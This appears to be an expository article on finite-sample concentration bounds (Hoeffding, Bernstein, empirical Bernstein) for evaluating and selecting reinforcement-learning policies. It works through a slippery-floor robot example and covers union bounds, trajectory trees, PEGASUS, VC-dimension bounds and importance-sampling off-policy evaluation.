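# How closely measured loss tracks expected loss in reinforcement learning: finite-sample bounds of Hoeffding type for policies and predictors

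## Measured loss, expected loss and Hoeffding's inequality

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which programs act step by step and receive rewards for the results. Examples include a robot finding its way through a building, a program playing chess, and a language model booking a trip. A program's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Developers judge a policy from a finite number of trial runs, and the average over those runs differs by chance from the average that endless runs would produce. Concentration inequalities limit how large that difference is likely to be. The most widely used is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It requires that each measurement lie in a known range and that the measurements be independent. In reinforcement learning, the range is usually easy to state, but independence is harder to ensure.

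### A robot on a slippery floor

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define it in *Reinforcement Learning* by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor γ (gamma) that shrinks each later reward, and a distribution of start states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

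Their simplest example is navigation, and a small version is enough here. A robot moves on a floor of 20 cells and has to reach a charging dock at the edge. The state is the cell the robot stands in, so the number of states S is 20. The actions are one step north, south, east or west, so the number of actions A is 4. The floor is slippery, so the robot sometimes slides into a neighbouring cell it did not aim for. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each cell.

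An episode is one run from a random start cell that ends at the dock or after H = 30 moves, where H is the horizon. Its trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. Its return is its total reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a discount factor γ below 1, a success after d steps would have a return of γ^d, which favours short routes and still lies between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 minus the return.

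The expected return V(π) of a policy π is its true probability of reaching the dock. The empirical return V̂(π) is the fraction of successes in n recorded episodes. The difference between them is the generalization gap, which has the same size whether we measure returns or losses. Episodes are independent as long as the start and slips are freshly drawn for each one and the policy does not change between episodes.

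The same framework covers predictors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that binary classification is a Markov decision process with a horizon of one, in which the input is the start state, the predicted label is the action, and a correct prediction earns a reward of 1. Each independent labelled example then corresponds to an episode. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call the expected loss "population loss".

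### The inequality and its proof

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, with each Xᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let Sₙ be their sum. In the general form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, for any t > 0,

P(Sₙ − E[Sₙ] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

The same limit holds for deviations downwards, so a factor of 2 in front covers both directions. For an average of n returns that all lie between 0 and 1, setting t = nε gives

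P(|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The variables need not share one distribution, as *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) notes in its version of the inequality. A tester could therefore start the robot from each cell in turn instead of at random, and the inequality would still hold for the average over those starts.

The proof is short, and it is worth following because it shows exactly where independence enters. Write Yᵢ = Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] and pick any s > 0. The sum of the Yᵢ reaches t exactly when exp(s ΣYᵢ) reaches exp(st). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative variable reaches a level c to its mean divided by c, so

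P(ΣYᵢ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) · E[exp(s ΣYᵢ)].

The expectation on the right is the moment generating function of the sum. Because the Yᵢ are independent, it equals the product of the factors E[exp(sYᵢ)]. Hoeffding's lemma, which TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* sets out, then bounds each factor, because a variable Y with mean zero and values between a and b satisfies E[exp(sY)] ≤ exp(s²(b − a)²/8).

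Lecture notes from Michigan State University prove Hoeffding's lemma for a symmetric range from −B to B. The exponential curve is convex, so between −B and B it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging that line over a variable of mean zero gives ½exp(−sB) + ½exp(sB). As a power series this is the sum of (sB)^(2k)/(2k)!, and since (2k)! is at least 2^k · k!, the total is at most exp(s²B²/2), which is the lemma's bound with b − a = 2B. For an asymmetric range, the usual proof expands the logarithm of the moment generating function to second order and uses the fact that a variable on an interval of length b − a has variance at most (b − a)²/4.

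Multiplying the factors gives exp(−st + s²D/8), where D is the sum of the squared ranges. This is smallest at s = 4t/D, where it equals exp(−2t²/D), the inequality above. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on the 1963 results until Michel Talagrand supplied some missing factors in 1995.

### From a probability to a number of episodes

In practice one fixes a permitted error ε (epsilon) and a permitted failure probability δ (delta) and solves for n. Setting 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ gives

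n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is ln 40 / 0.005, or about 737.8, so 738 independent episodes are enough to put the robot's measured success rate within 5 percentage points of its true rate with 95 per cent confidence. A one-sided bound, which guards only against the true rate being more than 5 percentage points below the measured one, replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and needs 600 episodes.

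Increasing precision takes far more episodes than increasing confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the requirement to 2,952 episodes, while cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 1,199. The requirement does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the horizon, so 738 episodes suffice even for a robot in a warehouse of a million cells, provided that the policy is fixed and the return stays between 0 and 1.

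The number of episodes needed does depend on the range of the returns, which can grow with the horizon. For returns between a and b, it is (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). If the robot could earn up to 1 at every step, its return would range from 0 to 30, and the same absolute error of 0.05 would require 900 times as many episodes, about 664,000. An error of 5% of the range, or 1.5, would still require only 738. If these rewards were discounted by γ and episodes had no cut-off, the range would be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

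This inversion is still routine. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies risk-sensitive agents. It applies a utility function u to values and uses a range of width 2|u(−H_γ)|, where H_γ is the upper limit on a value. Substituting that width into the general formula gives the paper's sample size for one state and action, 2u(−H_γ)² ln(2/δ)/ε².

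Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every distribution on the range. The textbook normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee, needs only 385 episodes for the same error and confidence, even at a success rate of one half, where the variance is greatest. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. This is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but it is a poor choice when the interval is used to decide whether a policy is safe to run.

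### Bernstein's inequality

A robot that reaches the dock 98 times in 100 has returns that hardly vary, and Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of this. Bernstein's inequality does. For independent variables with common variance σ² that exceed their mean by at most b, Agarwal and colleagues give a form equivalent to

P(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2bε/3)),

where X̄ is the average and μ its expectation. At a success rate of 0.98 the variance is 0.0196, and the two-sided requirement for ε = δ = 0.05 drops from 738 episodes to 108. At a success rate of one half the variance is 0.25 and Bernstein's inequality needs 787, slightly more than Hoeffding's. Its advantage therefore depends on the variance being small.

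The difficulty is that the tester does not know the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance Vₙ and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expectation exceeds the average by no more than

√(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The constants are larger to account for the error in estimating the variance from the same data. For the robot with 98 per cent successes, 738 episodes give a one-sided margin of 0.026, against 0.045 from Hoeffding's inequality. With only 100 episodes, Hoeffding's margin is slightly smaller, at 0.122 against 0.125. *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) describes such empirical bounds as typically sharper than Hoeffding's, with no assumption beyond a bounded range, but whether they are sharper depends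 on the sample size. In the tests in *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021), Maurer and Pontil's bound was weaker than Hoeffding's below about 600 observations.

### Choosing a policy on the same data

The results above hold for a policy fixed before anyone looks at the episodes. Developers usually try many policies and keep the one with the best score, which is partly a matter of luck. The proof then no longer applies, because once developers choose a policy by its recorded returns, those returns are no longer independent draws around its true mean. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true success rate of exactly one half, and each runs for its own 738 episodes. Any single policy has well under a 1 per cent chance of scoring 0.55 or more, but the chance that at least one does is above 95 per cent, and a developer would pick a policy that did. In the extreme case, a predictor that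 memorises its training labels has an empirical loss of zero whatever its expected loss.

When a policy is chosen using a data set, one remedy is to evaluate it on samples that played no part in the choice, as Jiang and Li require for the estimators they study. Then 738 new episodes are enough to certify the chosen policy, as before, but we can't tell from them whether the search missed a much better one.

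The other remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once, which is uniform convergence. *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) takes this route, with a lower limit on the expected return that covers all policies in a class. For a finite class the tool is the union bound: the chance that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. With K policies, the chance that some policy's gap reaches ε is at most 2K exp(−2nε²), so

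n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

suffices for all K together. The union bound needs no independence between the policies' scores, so one batch of episodes may serve for all of them if each episode can score each policy. Only the logarithm of K enters.

A deterministic policy assigns one of A directions to each of the S cells, so the robot has A^S deterministic policies, and ln(A^S) = S ln A. With 20 cells and four directions, that is 4^20, or about a trillion. If the robot can also move diagonally, A is 8 and there are about a million times as many policies. The table gives the requirement for ε = δ = 0.05, assuming that every episode can be used to score every policy.

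| Candidates | Number of policies K | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 1 | 738 |
| A shortlist | 1,000 | 2,120 |
| All deterministic policies, A = 4 | 4^20 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 | 6,283 |
| All deterministic policies, A = 8 | 8^20 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 | 9,056 |

Doubling the number of actions adds S ln 2/(2ε²), about 2,773 episodes. Doubling the number of cells adds more, because S multiplies the logarithm. With four directions, 40 cells require 11,829 episodes in total.

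A uniform guarantee also shows how good the winner is. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest empirical return and π* the truly best one in the class. If every gap is at most ε, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π̂ had the top score. So after 6,283 episodes, the chosen policy reaches the dock at most 10 percentage points less often than the best possible set of arrows. Getting within 5 points requires an ε of 0.025 and 25,132 episodes. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same formula for classifiers and call it the "Occam's razor" bound.

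With K candidates and n samples, the error shrinks like √(ln K / n). According to Foster and Rakhlin, that rate is the best possible for bounded losses in general, though extra structure can improve it to (ln K)/n, as with squared error when the class contains the true regression function. Maurer and Pontil propose picking the candidate with the lowest sum of empirical loss and a penalty for the sample variance of its loss. They argue that this candidate's excess over the best expected loss can fall like 1/n in cases where minimizing empirical loss alone does no better than 1/√n. For infinite classes, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, ln K is infinite, so bounds use measures of richness such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension instead.

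*3SPO* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses the same combination of inequalities on a smaller scale. It estimates each action's success rate from rewards of 0 or 1. At index i, the estimate for action a, based on N(a) samples, differs from the true rate by more than √(ln i / N(a)) with probability at most 2/i². The probability that this happens for at least one of the A actions is at most 2A/i². These bounds have a finite sum over i, so with probability one the estimates differ from the true rates by more than these margins only finitely many times.

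### Dependent steps and unseen actions

The robot's 738 episodes contain up to 22,140 moves, but the moves are not independent samples. Suppose we want to estimate how often the robot stands next to the dock. A robot in the far corner cannot be there one move later, so neighbouring records largely repeat each other, and the moment generating function of their sum does not factor into a product. Treating each episode as one sample avoids this problem, but it reduces 30 recorded moves to a single sample and does not help when the data are one long trajectory. Versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains can use the individual moves in both cases, with a bound that is looser when the chain takes longer to become nearly independent of its earlier states.

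The figure of 6,283 has a different weakness because it assumes that every episode can score every policy. This assumption holds for predictors, since one labelled picture is enough to check each of a trillion classifiers, but an episode provides much less information about other policies. If the robot went north from a cell where another policy would send it east, the record does not show where it would have landed. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor, who observes the effects of only the treatments prescribed. *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* identifies the missing information as the random disturbances, which here are the slips of the floor. Anyone who knew them could recompute the episode under a different policy, but in practice they usually go unrecorded. A simulator that can replay its own randomness solves this problem and lets policies share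 episodes.

Without such a simulator, the direct method requires a separate batch of 6,283 episodes for each of the 4^20 policies, or about 7 × 10^15 episodes in all. Recording episodes of random moves and searching for those that agree with a given policy is also impractical. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that uniformly random actions match a deterministic policy through all H steps with probability 1/A^H, which is about one in 10^18 for four directions and an episode of 30 moves.

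## Choosing among many policies with simulated trajectories

A simulator removes part of this difficulty, because its user can go back to a state and try another action there. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (1999), Kearns, Mansour and Ng used this to evaluate every policy in a class with one batch of simulated experience. Running each of N policies separately takes a number of simulator calls proportional to N. They wanted that number to grow only with ln N, as the sample size does for predictors.

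The POMDPs of the title are partially observable Markov decision processes. A policy in a POMDP receives only an observation of each state, and its action may depend on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. In an elevator example from Kearns and colleagues, the simulator tracks how long each passenger has waited, but the controller may use only the call buttons that passengers have pressed. Their simulator takes any state and action and returns a random next state, an observation and a reward. The number of states can be infinite.

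### Trajectory trees

A trajectory tree stores one random outcome for every action at every node. Its root holds the start state. The developer calls the simulator once for each action at the root and stores each resulting state and observation as a child, with the reward on the connecting branch. The developer then repeats this step at each new node until the tree is H levels deep.

To score a policy, the developer starts at the root of a tree and gives the policy the observation stored there. The policy picks an action, and the branch for that action leads to a child node. The policy then picks its next action based on the history so far, which now contains two observations, an action and a reward. The rewards along the path add up to the policy's return on that tree. The developer can score another policy on the same tree by following the path its actions select, without calling the simulator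 again. The average return over m trees is the estimate V̂(π).

Different policies' returns on the same tree are dependent, since two policies that agree on their first three moves share the first three outcomes. But Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the returns of one policy on different trees be independent. Kearns and colleagues show this by changing the order of construction. They fix a policy π before any tree exists and build only the path that π takes, calling the simulator with π's chosen action at each state. They then fill in the other branches. Each call draws from a distribution that depends only on the state and action, so the order does not affect the distribution of the finished tree. The path built first is an ordinary episode of π, so its return has the right expectation. The m returns are independent because separate trees use separate draws.

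Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before. If the returns lie in a range of width Vmax, all N averages are within ε of their expected values with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ (Vmax²/(2ε²)) ln(2N/δ),

which is of order (Vmax/ε)² ln(N/δ). The policy with the best average is then within 2ε of the best in the class, by the argument already given for uniform convergence.

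### When shared trees are cheaper

For 1,000 policies, a horizon of 10, returns between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(40,000)/0.02 ≈ 529.8, so 530 trees are enough. With two actions, each tree has 2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2,046 branches. Each branch requires one simulator call, so the 530 trees require about 1.08 million calls. Running each policy separately requires 530 episodes of 10 steps for each of the 1,000 policies, or 5.3 million calls.

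With four actions, a tree has 1,398,100 branches, so the 530 trees take 741 million calls, about 140 times as many as separate runs. Both methods need 530 repetitions, so a full tree, whose size is of order A^H, saves calls only if it has fewer branches than the N × H calls needed to run every policy once. That limit is 10,000 here, and even a tree with three actions exceeds it, with 88,572 branches. With four actions, full trees would start to save calls at about 140,000 policies.

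But most branches of such a tree are useless because no candidate policy takes them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) modifies the method to draw only outcomes that some policy in the class can reach. At any level, N deterministic policies take at most N different branches, so a pruned tree never needs more simulator calls than one separate run of each policy. For 1,000 policies and four actions, it has at most 340 branches in the first four levels and 1,000 in each of the other six. Sharing trees therefore takes at most 6,340 calls per tree and 3.4 million in all, fewer than running each policy separately.

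Li's version also draws each combination of step, state and action only once per tree, even if several paths lead there. For the robot on the slippery floor, each tree needs one random start and one outcome for each combination of 30 steps, 20 cells and 4 directions. These 2,400 calls determine the return of all 4^20 policies. A policy never uses the same stored outcome twice, because the step number keeps rising, so its return has the same distribution as in an ordinary episode. The 6,283 repetitions needed for ε = δ = 0.05 take about 15 million calls, while running each policy separately would take 7 × 10^15 episodes. Finding the best of the trillion policies on these data is a separate computing problem.

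How much pruning helps depends on the policy class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure this by the class's spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic process. The spanning capacity is at most the smallest of A^H, N and SA, and can be far lower. Suppose each policy takes action 0 everywhere except in one state, where it takes action 1. Together, these policies can reach at most h + 1 pairs at step h, however many states there are, so a tree of depth 10 needs no more than 65 calls.

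Jia and colleagues also prove that the number of calls must grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity divided by ε². In their proof, they hide a reward at one of the pairs reachable at a given step. Each episode visits only one of these pairs, so a learner has to try them one by one, as if choosing among that many slot machines. Any method therefore needs exponentially many calls for classes that can reach all A^H action sequences.

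### Learning from random episodes

Kearns and colleagues also analyse a much weaker simulator, which always begins at the start state and picks every action uniformly at random. Let P(h) be the product of the probabilities of the observations and transitions in a history h, given its actions. Random play produces h with probability A^(−H) P(h). A deterministic policy π produces h with probability P(h) if π would choose every action in h, and with probability zero otherwise.

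Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a random episode agrees with π with probability A^(−H). Dividing A^(−H) P(h) by that probability leaves P(h), so the agreeing episodes have the same distribution as episodes produced by π. The developer can therefore average their returns as trials of π. Each episode is a trial of every policy that agrees with it.

With two actions and a horizon of 10, on average one random episode in 1,024 agrees with a given policy. Averaging 530 agreeing episodes per policy therefore requires about 543,000 episodes, or 5.4 million steps. A guarantee requires more, since some policies will have fewer than 530. The theorem of Kearns and colleagues requires 2^(H+3) (Vmax/ε)² ln(2N/δ) episodes, about 8.7 million here, though its constants are loose. Jia and colleagues instead average over all episodes, multiplying each agreeing return by A^H, a simple importance weight,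 and counting the other episodes as zero.

The table compares the methods for the example with 1,000 policies. The figures for random episodes are those that give 530 agreeing episodes on average.

| Method | Calls or steps, A = 2 | Calls or steps, A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 5.3 million | 5.3 million |
| Full trees | 1.08 million | 741 million |
| Pruned trees | at most 1.07 million | at most 3.4 million |
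| Random episodes | 5.4 million | 5.6 billion |

A learner that can't return to a chosen state may need many more episodes, even if it chooses its actions more cleverly. Jia and colleagues construct a class for which the number of episodes from the start state must grow faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. Even with a simulator that lets the learner query any state and action, policy search can still need exponentially many samples, as Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. Their example resembles a combination lock, in which a single wrong action forfeits the reward. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't tell which position of the lock it has reached.

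### Infinitely many policies

For infinite classes, Kearns and colleagues replace ln N with a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of two-valued functions shatters a set of d inputs if its members produce all 2^d patterns of outputs on them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Suppose each policy has a robot return to its dock whenever its battery is below a particular threshold. At any one battery level, the robot returns under some thresholds and not under others. But given two levels, there is no threshold under which it returns at the higher level and not at the lower one. The VC dimension of this set of policies is therefore 1, even though the set is infinite. For policies that compare a weighted sum of observations with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters.

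A class of binary functions with VC dimension d produces at most (ek/d)^d patterns on k inputs, when k is at least d. For d = 3 and k = 100, that is about 744,000 of the 2^100 (roughly 10^30) possible patterns. A deterministic policy with two actions is a binary function of histories, and m trees contain at most m · 2^(H+1) histories. If two policies earn different returns on a tree, they must choose different actions at one of its nodes. So the class can produce at most (e · m · 2^(H+1)/d)^d different sets of paths through the m trees.

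The logarithm of this number grows roughly as H × d and takes the place of ln N. An extra step in the proof deals with the fact that the possible paths depend on the sampled trees. The requirement becomes of order

(Vmax/ε)² (H · d + ln(1/δ))

trees. The number of states does not appear, and the number of trees grows only linearly with the horizon, although each full tree still grows exponentially.

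The same result extends to randomized policies. Kearns and colleagues attach a fresh random number between 0 and 1 to every state. With two actions, the policy takes the first if this number is at most its probability of taking that action, so the choice is deterministic once the number is given. When there are more than two actions, A in total, they encode each action as a string of bits and choose one bit at a time, which lengthens the horizon from H to H log₂ A. The number of trees therefore grows with the logarithm of A if the VC dimension of the resulting two-action policies is fixed.

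### Searching without building whole trees

Full trees soon become too large to build. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, rewards after step 51 add at most ε/2 to a return, so the developer can stop there. But a two-action tree of that depth has about 4.5 × 10^15 branches.

Kearns and colleagues therefore propose building the trees only as they are needed. A local search scores one policy, alters it slightly and scores it again. Each score needs only one path through each tree, so the program calls the simulator only for missing nodes on that path and keeps the results. In the earlier example, one step of the search takes at most 530 × 10 = 5,300 calls for any number of actions, and 200 steps take at most 1.06 million. The guarantee still holds even though earlier scores influence which policies the search tries next, because it covers every policy in the class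 at once and the outcome at a node has the same distribution whenever the program draws it.

This removes the exponential computation from each step, but the number of steps may still be large. If only one leaf of a two-action tree has a reward, a search that begins with random choices may need about 2^H attempts to find it. Lazy trees suit problems with frequent intermediate rewards, or problems where the search can start from a reasonable policy.

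Ng and Jordan, in *PEGASUS* (2000), avoid storing trees by controlling the simulator's random numbers. They draw a start state and a list of random numbers in advance, which together form a "scenario", and run every policy on the same scenarios. Each scenario is a compact form of a trajectory tree. All nodes at the same level share one number, but any single policy uses it only once, so the policy's returns on different scenarios remain independent. The number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the horizon. As Kearns and colleagues noted, this limits the number of random lists, not simulator calls. Scoring all 1,000 policies on 530 scenarios would still take 5.3 million calls. Because the scenarios are fixed, a policy always gets the same score, so standard optimization methods can search for the best policy.

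Ng and Jordan tested the method on a simulated bicycle whose rider had to reach a goal one kilometre away. They used only 30 scenarios of up to 500 steps and tuned the weights on 15 features of the state. Each of 10 training runs produced a policy, which they tested on 50 rides. The longest route in all 500 rides was about 1.07 km, whereas earlier work on the same simulator had reported routes of about 7 km. The theory does not explain this success, because with 30 scenarios Hoeffding's two-sided margin at 95 per cent confidence is a quarter of the range of returns, even for one fixed policy. The evidence that the policies worked comes from the separate test rides.

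### When a simple class is not enough

With infinitely many actions, the method can fail even for policies as simple as always taking the same action. Ng and Jordan give an example in which every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected return of zero. Their simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives −1 if the number falls in a set assigned to the chosen action. Each action has a different set, which covers half of the interval. They choose the sets so that, for any finite list of drawn numbers, some action's set contains none of them. The policy that always takes that action scores +1 in every simulated scenario. A differently written simulator of the same process would not have this fault, so a guarantee has to restrict the simulator as well as the policies.

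Ng and Jordan did this by requiring that a small change in a state or random number cause only a limited change in the next state. Bartlett and Tewari's *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (2006) replaces this smoothness condition with a limit on computation. Each policy has d real parameters, and programs that use at most τ arithmetic operations or comparisons compute the action, the next state and the reward. A complete simulated return then takes at most 6τH operations.

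A known theorem turns this count into a limit on the pseudodimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical values by asking whether each value exceeds a threshold. For rewards between 0 and R, the number of simulated trajectories is of order

R² H d τ / ((1 − γ)² ε²),

apart from a logarithmic factor. It does not depend on the number of dimensions of the state. The result covers linear systems with unbounded actions, for which the smoothness condition fails. As a practical recipe it is far too loose. For 30 parameters, 100 operations, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and an error of one tenth of the range, the explicit constants in the proof require about 800 billion trajectories.

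Bartlett and Tewari also show why limiting the richness of single steps would not be enough. In their example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward equals the state. Each policy has a finite list of positive numbers. From a state on its list, it moves to exactly 0 and stays there. From any other positive state, it moves to a point just below 0, then to −1, and stays there. One step from a positive state therefore leads to 0 or just below it under every policy, but two steps lead to either 0 or −1, depending on whether the starting state is on the policy's list.

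A learner can put every sampled start on the list and obtain an excellent score that doesn't predict performance on new starts. For any method of choosing a policy from a finite sample, there is a distribution of starts for which the expected loss relative to the best policy in the class is at least γ²/(1 − γ) minus a small margin. With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 8.1, where returns lie between −10 and 10. A second example gives almost the same loss even though its one-step pseudodimension is only 1.

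### Sharing data without a simulator

Liu, Chen and Zhang report in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that most practitioners still run and evaluate each policy separately. Some newer methods share real samples among policies, much as pruned trees share simulated ones. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) describes an earlier technique that draws one sample at a state for all the policies that take the same action there. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) considers decisions whose expected reward is a linear function of known features. One observation then also helps estimate the rewards of other actions, so policies can share data even where they choose different actions.

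If the states are observed and few enough to recur, past records can also support a guarantee for all policies at once. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from episodes generated by one behaviour policy, then compute every policy's value in the estimated model. Their bounds depend on d_m, the smallest probability, over all steps, accessible states and actions, that the behaviour policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the return from an episode of H steps can be as large as H.

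Ignoring logarithmic factors, Yin and colleagues need about H²/(d_m ε²) episodes for one fixed policy. Their deterministic policies can take different actions in the same state at different steps, so there are A^(HS) of them. A union bound over these policies multiplies the requirement by the logarithm of their number, HS ln A, which raises it to about H³S/(d_m ε²). For policies whose values are close to the best in the estimated model, a finer analysis removes the factor S, and the resulting H³/(d_m ε²) matches their lower bound.

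None of these requirements contains A^H, because the estimated model combines transitions from all episodes that pass through the same state. The number of actions matters mainly through d_m, which is at most 1/(SA) if every state is accessible at some step. The amount of data required therefore grows roughly in proportion to A when the data are evenly spread. However, the behaviour policy must have a positive probability of taking every action in every accessible state. A policy that always goes north from some cell does not meet this condition, no matter how many episodes the data contain.

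## Judging a new policy from another policy's records

Developers judge a new policy from old records when a trial would be costly or dangerous, as with a rule for dosing an anaesthetic. The behaviour policy, which produced the records, must at least occasionally take each action that the new policy, called the target policy, would take. Judging every policy at once would require records of every action in every state. The basic tool is importance sampling, which gives a recorded episode more weight if the target policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to produce it.

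### The importance-weighted return

Let π_b be the behaviour policy and π_e the target policy. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product. The environment contributes the probabilities of the start state, the transitions and the rewards, and the policy contributes the probability of each action. When we divide the trajectory's probability under π_e by its probability under π_b, the environment's factors cancel. What remains is the importance weight

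W(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H)].

Developers can therefore compute W without a model of the environment, as long as they know both policies' action probabilities. Multiplying an episode's return R(τ) by its weight gives the importance-weighted return. Its expectation over episodes of the behaviour policy is

E_b[W(τ)R(τ)] = Σ P_b(τ) · (P_e(τ)/P_b(τ)) · R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ)R(τ) = V(π_e),

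so the average over n recorded episodes is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's expected return.

The sums include only trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. The last step therefore needs overlap, meaning that π_b must take an action with positive probability wherever π_e does. Without overlap, some terms are missing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that if returns are never negative, the missing terms can only make the estimate too low on average. A lower confidence limit on the target policy's return then remains valid, though it may be far below the true return.

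Each weighted return depends on a single episode, so the weighted returns are independent whenever the episodes are. Hoeffding's inequality applies, even if several behaviour policies produced the data, because the variables need not share one distribution. For returns between 0 and 1, however, the range of the variables is now the largest possible weight, w_max. To guard against the true return being more than ε below the estimate, we need

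n ≥ w_max² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

### What the largest weight costs

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among A actions and the target policy is deterministic. Then, as in the random-episode method of Jia and colleagues, an H-step episode has weight A^H if every action matches the target policy's choice, and zero otherwise.

With four actions and ten steps, w_max is 4^10 = 1,048,576. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.6 × 10^14 episodes. If the developer could run the target policy itself, 150 would be enough.

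Bernstein's inequality requires far fewer samples. The weight equals A^H with probability A^(−H) and is otherwise zero, so its second moment, the expectation of W², is A^(2H) · A^(−H) = A^H. The variance of the weighted return is at most A^H, which brings the requirement to about 6.5 × 10^8 samples. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) states the general rule that Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the worst-case weight and Bernstein-type bounds on its second moment. Here the worst-case weight contributes a factor of A^(2H) to Hoeffding's requirement, and the second moment contributes A^H to Bernstein's. Doubling the number of actions to eight multiplies Hoeffding's requirement by about a million and Bernstein's by about a thousand.

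Bernstein's figure is close to the number of episodes the problem really requires. Only one episode in 1,048,576 agrees with the target policy, so 6.5 × 10^8 episodes contain about 620 useful ones, not far above the 150 that direct trials would take. The number of episodes given by Hoeffding's figure would contain 157 million useful ones.

The number of episodes required falls quickly as the policies become more similar. If the behaviour policy takes the target's action 90 per cent of the time, the largest weight over ten steps is about 2.9, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,233 episodes. Over 100 steps, the same rate of agreement requires about 2 × 10^11 episodes.

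Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, express this through the second moment of the weights, d₂. The effective sample size is n/d₂, roughly the number of episodes of the target policy that would give the same precision. They also treat continuous actions, such as a motor torque drawn from a normal distribution. If the target's distribution is wider than the behaviour policy's, the weights have no upper limit and Hoeffding's inequality gives nothing at all. Their alternative uses only the second moment. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for returns between 0 and 1, the expected return is no lower than the estimate minus

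√((1 − δ)d₂ / (δn)).

For the uniform example this requires about 2 × 10^9 episodes, three times Bernstein's figure. The greater drawback is the δ in the denominator. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the requirement by more than ten, whereas Bernstein's rises by 77 per cent. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, show that the error of the plain estimate does grow like 1/√δ for some distributions whose weights have a finite second moment, so a tighter proof could not remove this dependence in general.

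### Cutting off the largest weights

A common remedy is to clip the weights, replacing every weight above a cut-off c with c. This introduces a bias, because the largest weights now count for too little. For returns between 0 and 1, Liang and colleagues bound the bias by d₂/c. They then choose c to minimize the total error bound, which gives a cut-off proportional to √n and an error of at most

2.57 √(d₂ ln(2/δ)/n).

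The bound again contains the logarithm of 1/δ and no longer contains the largest weight. But the cut-off depends on d₂, which a developer may not know because it depends on how often the environment leads to states where the policies differ.

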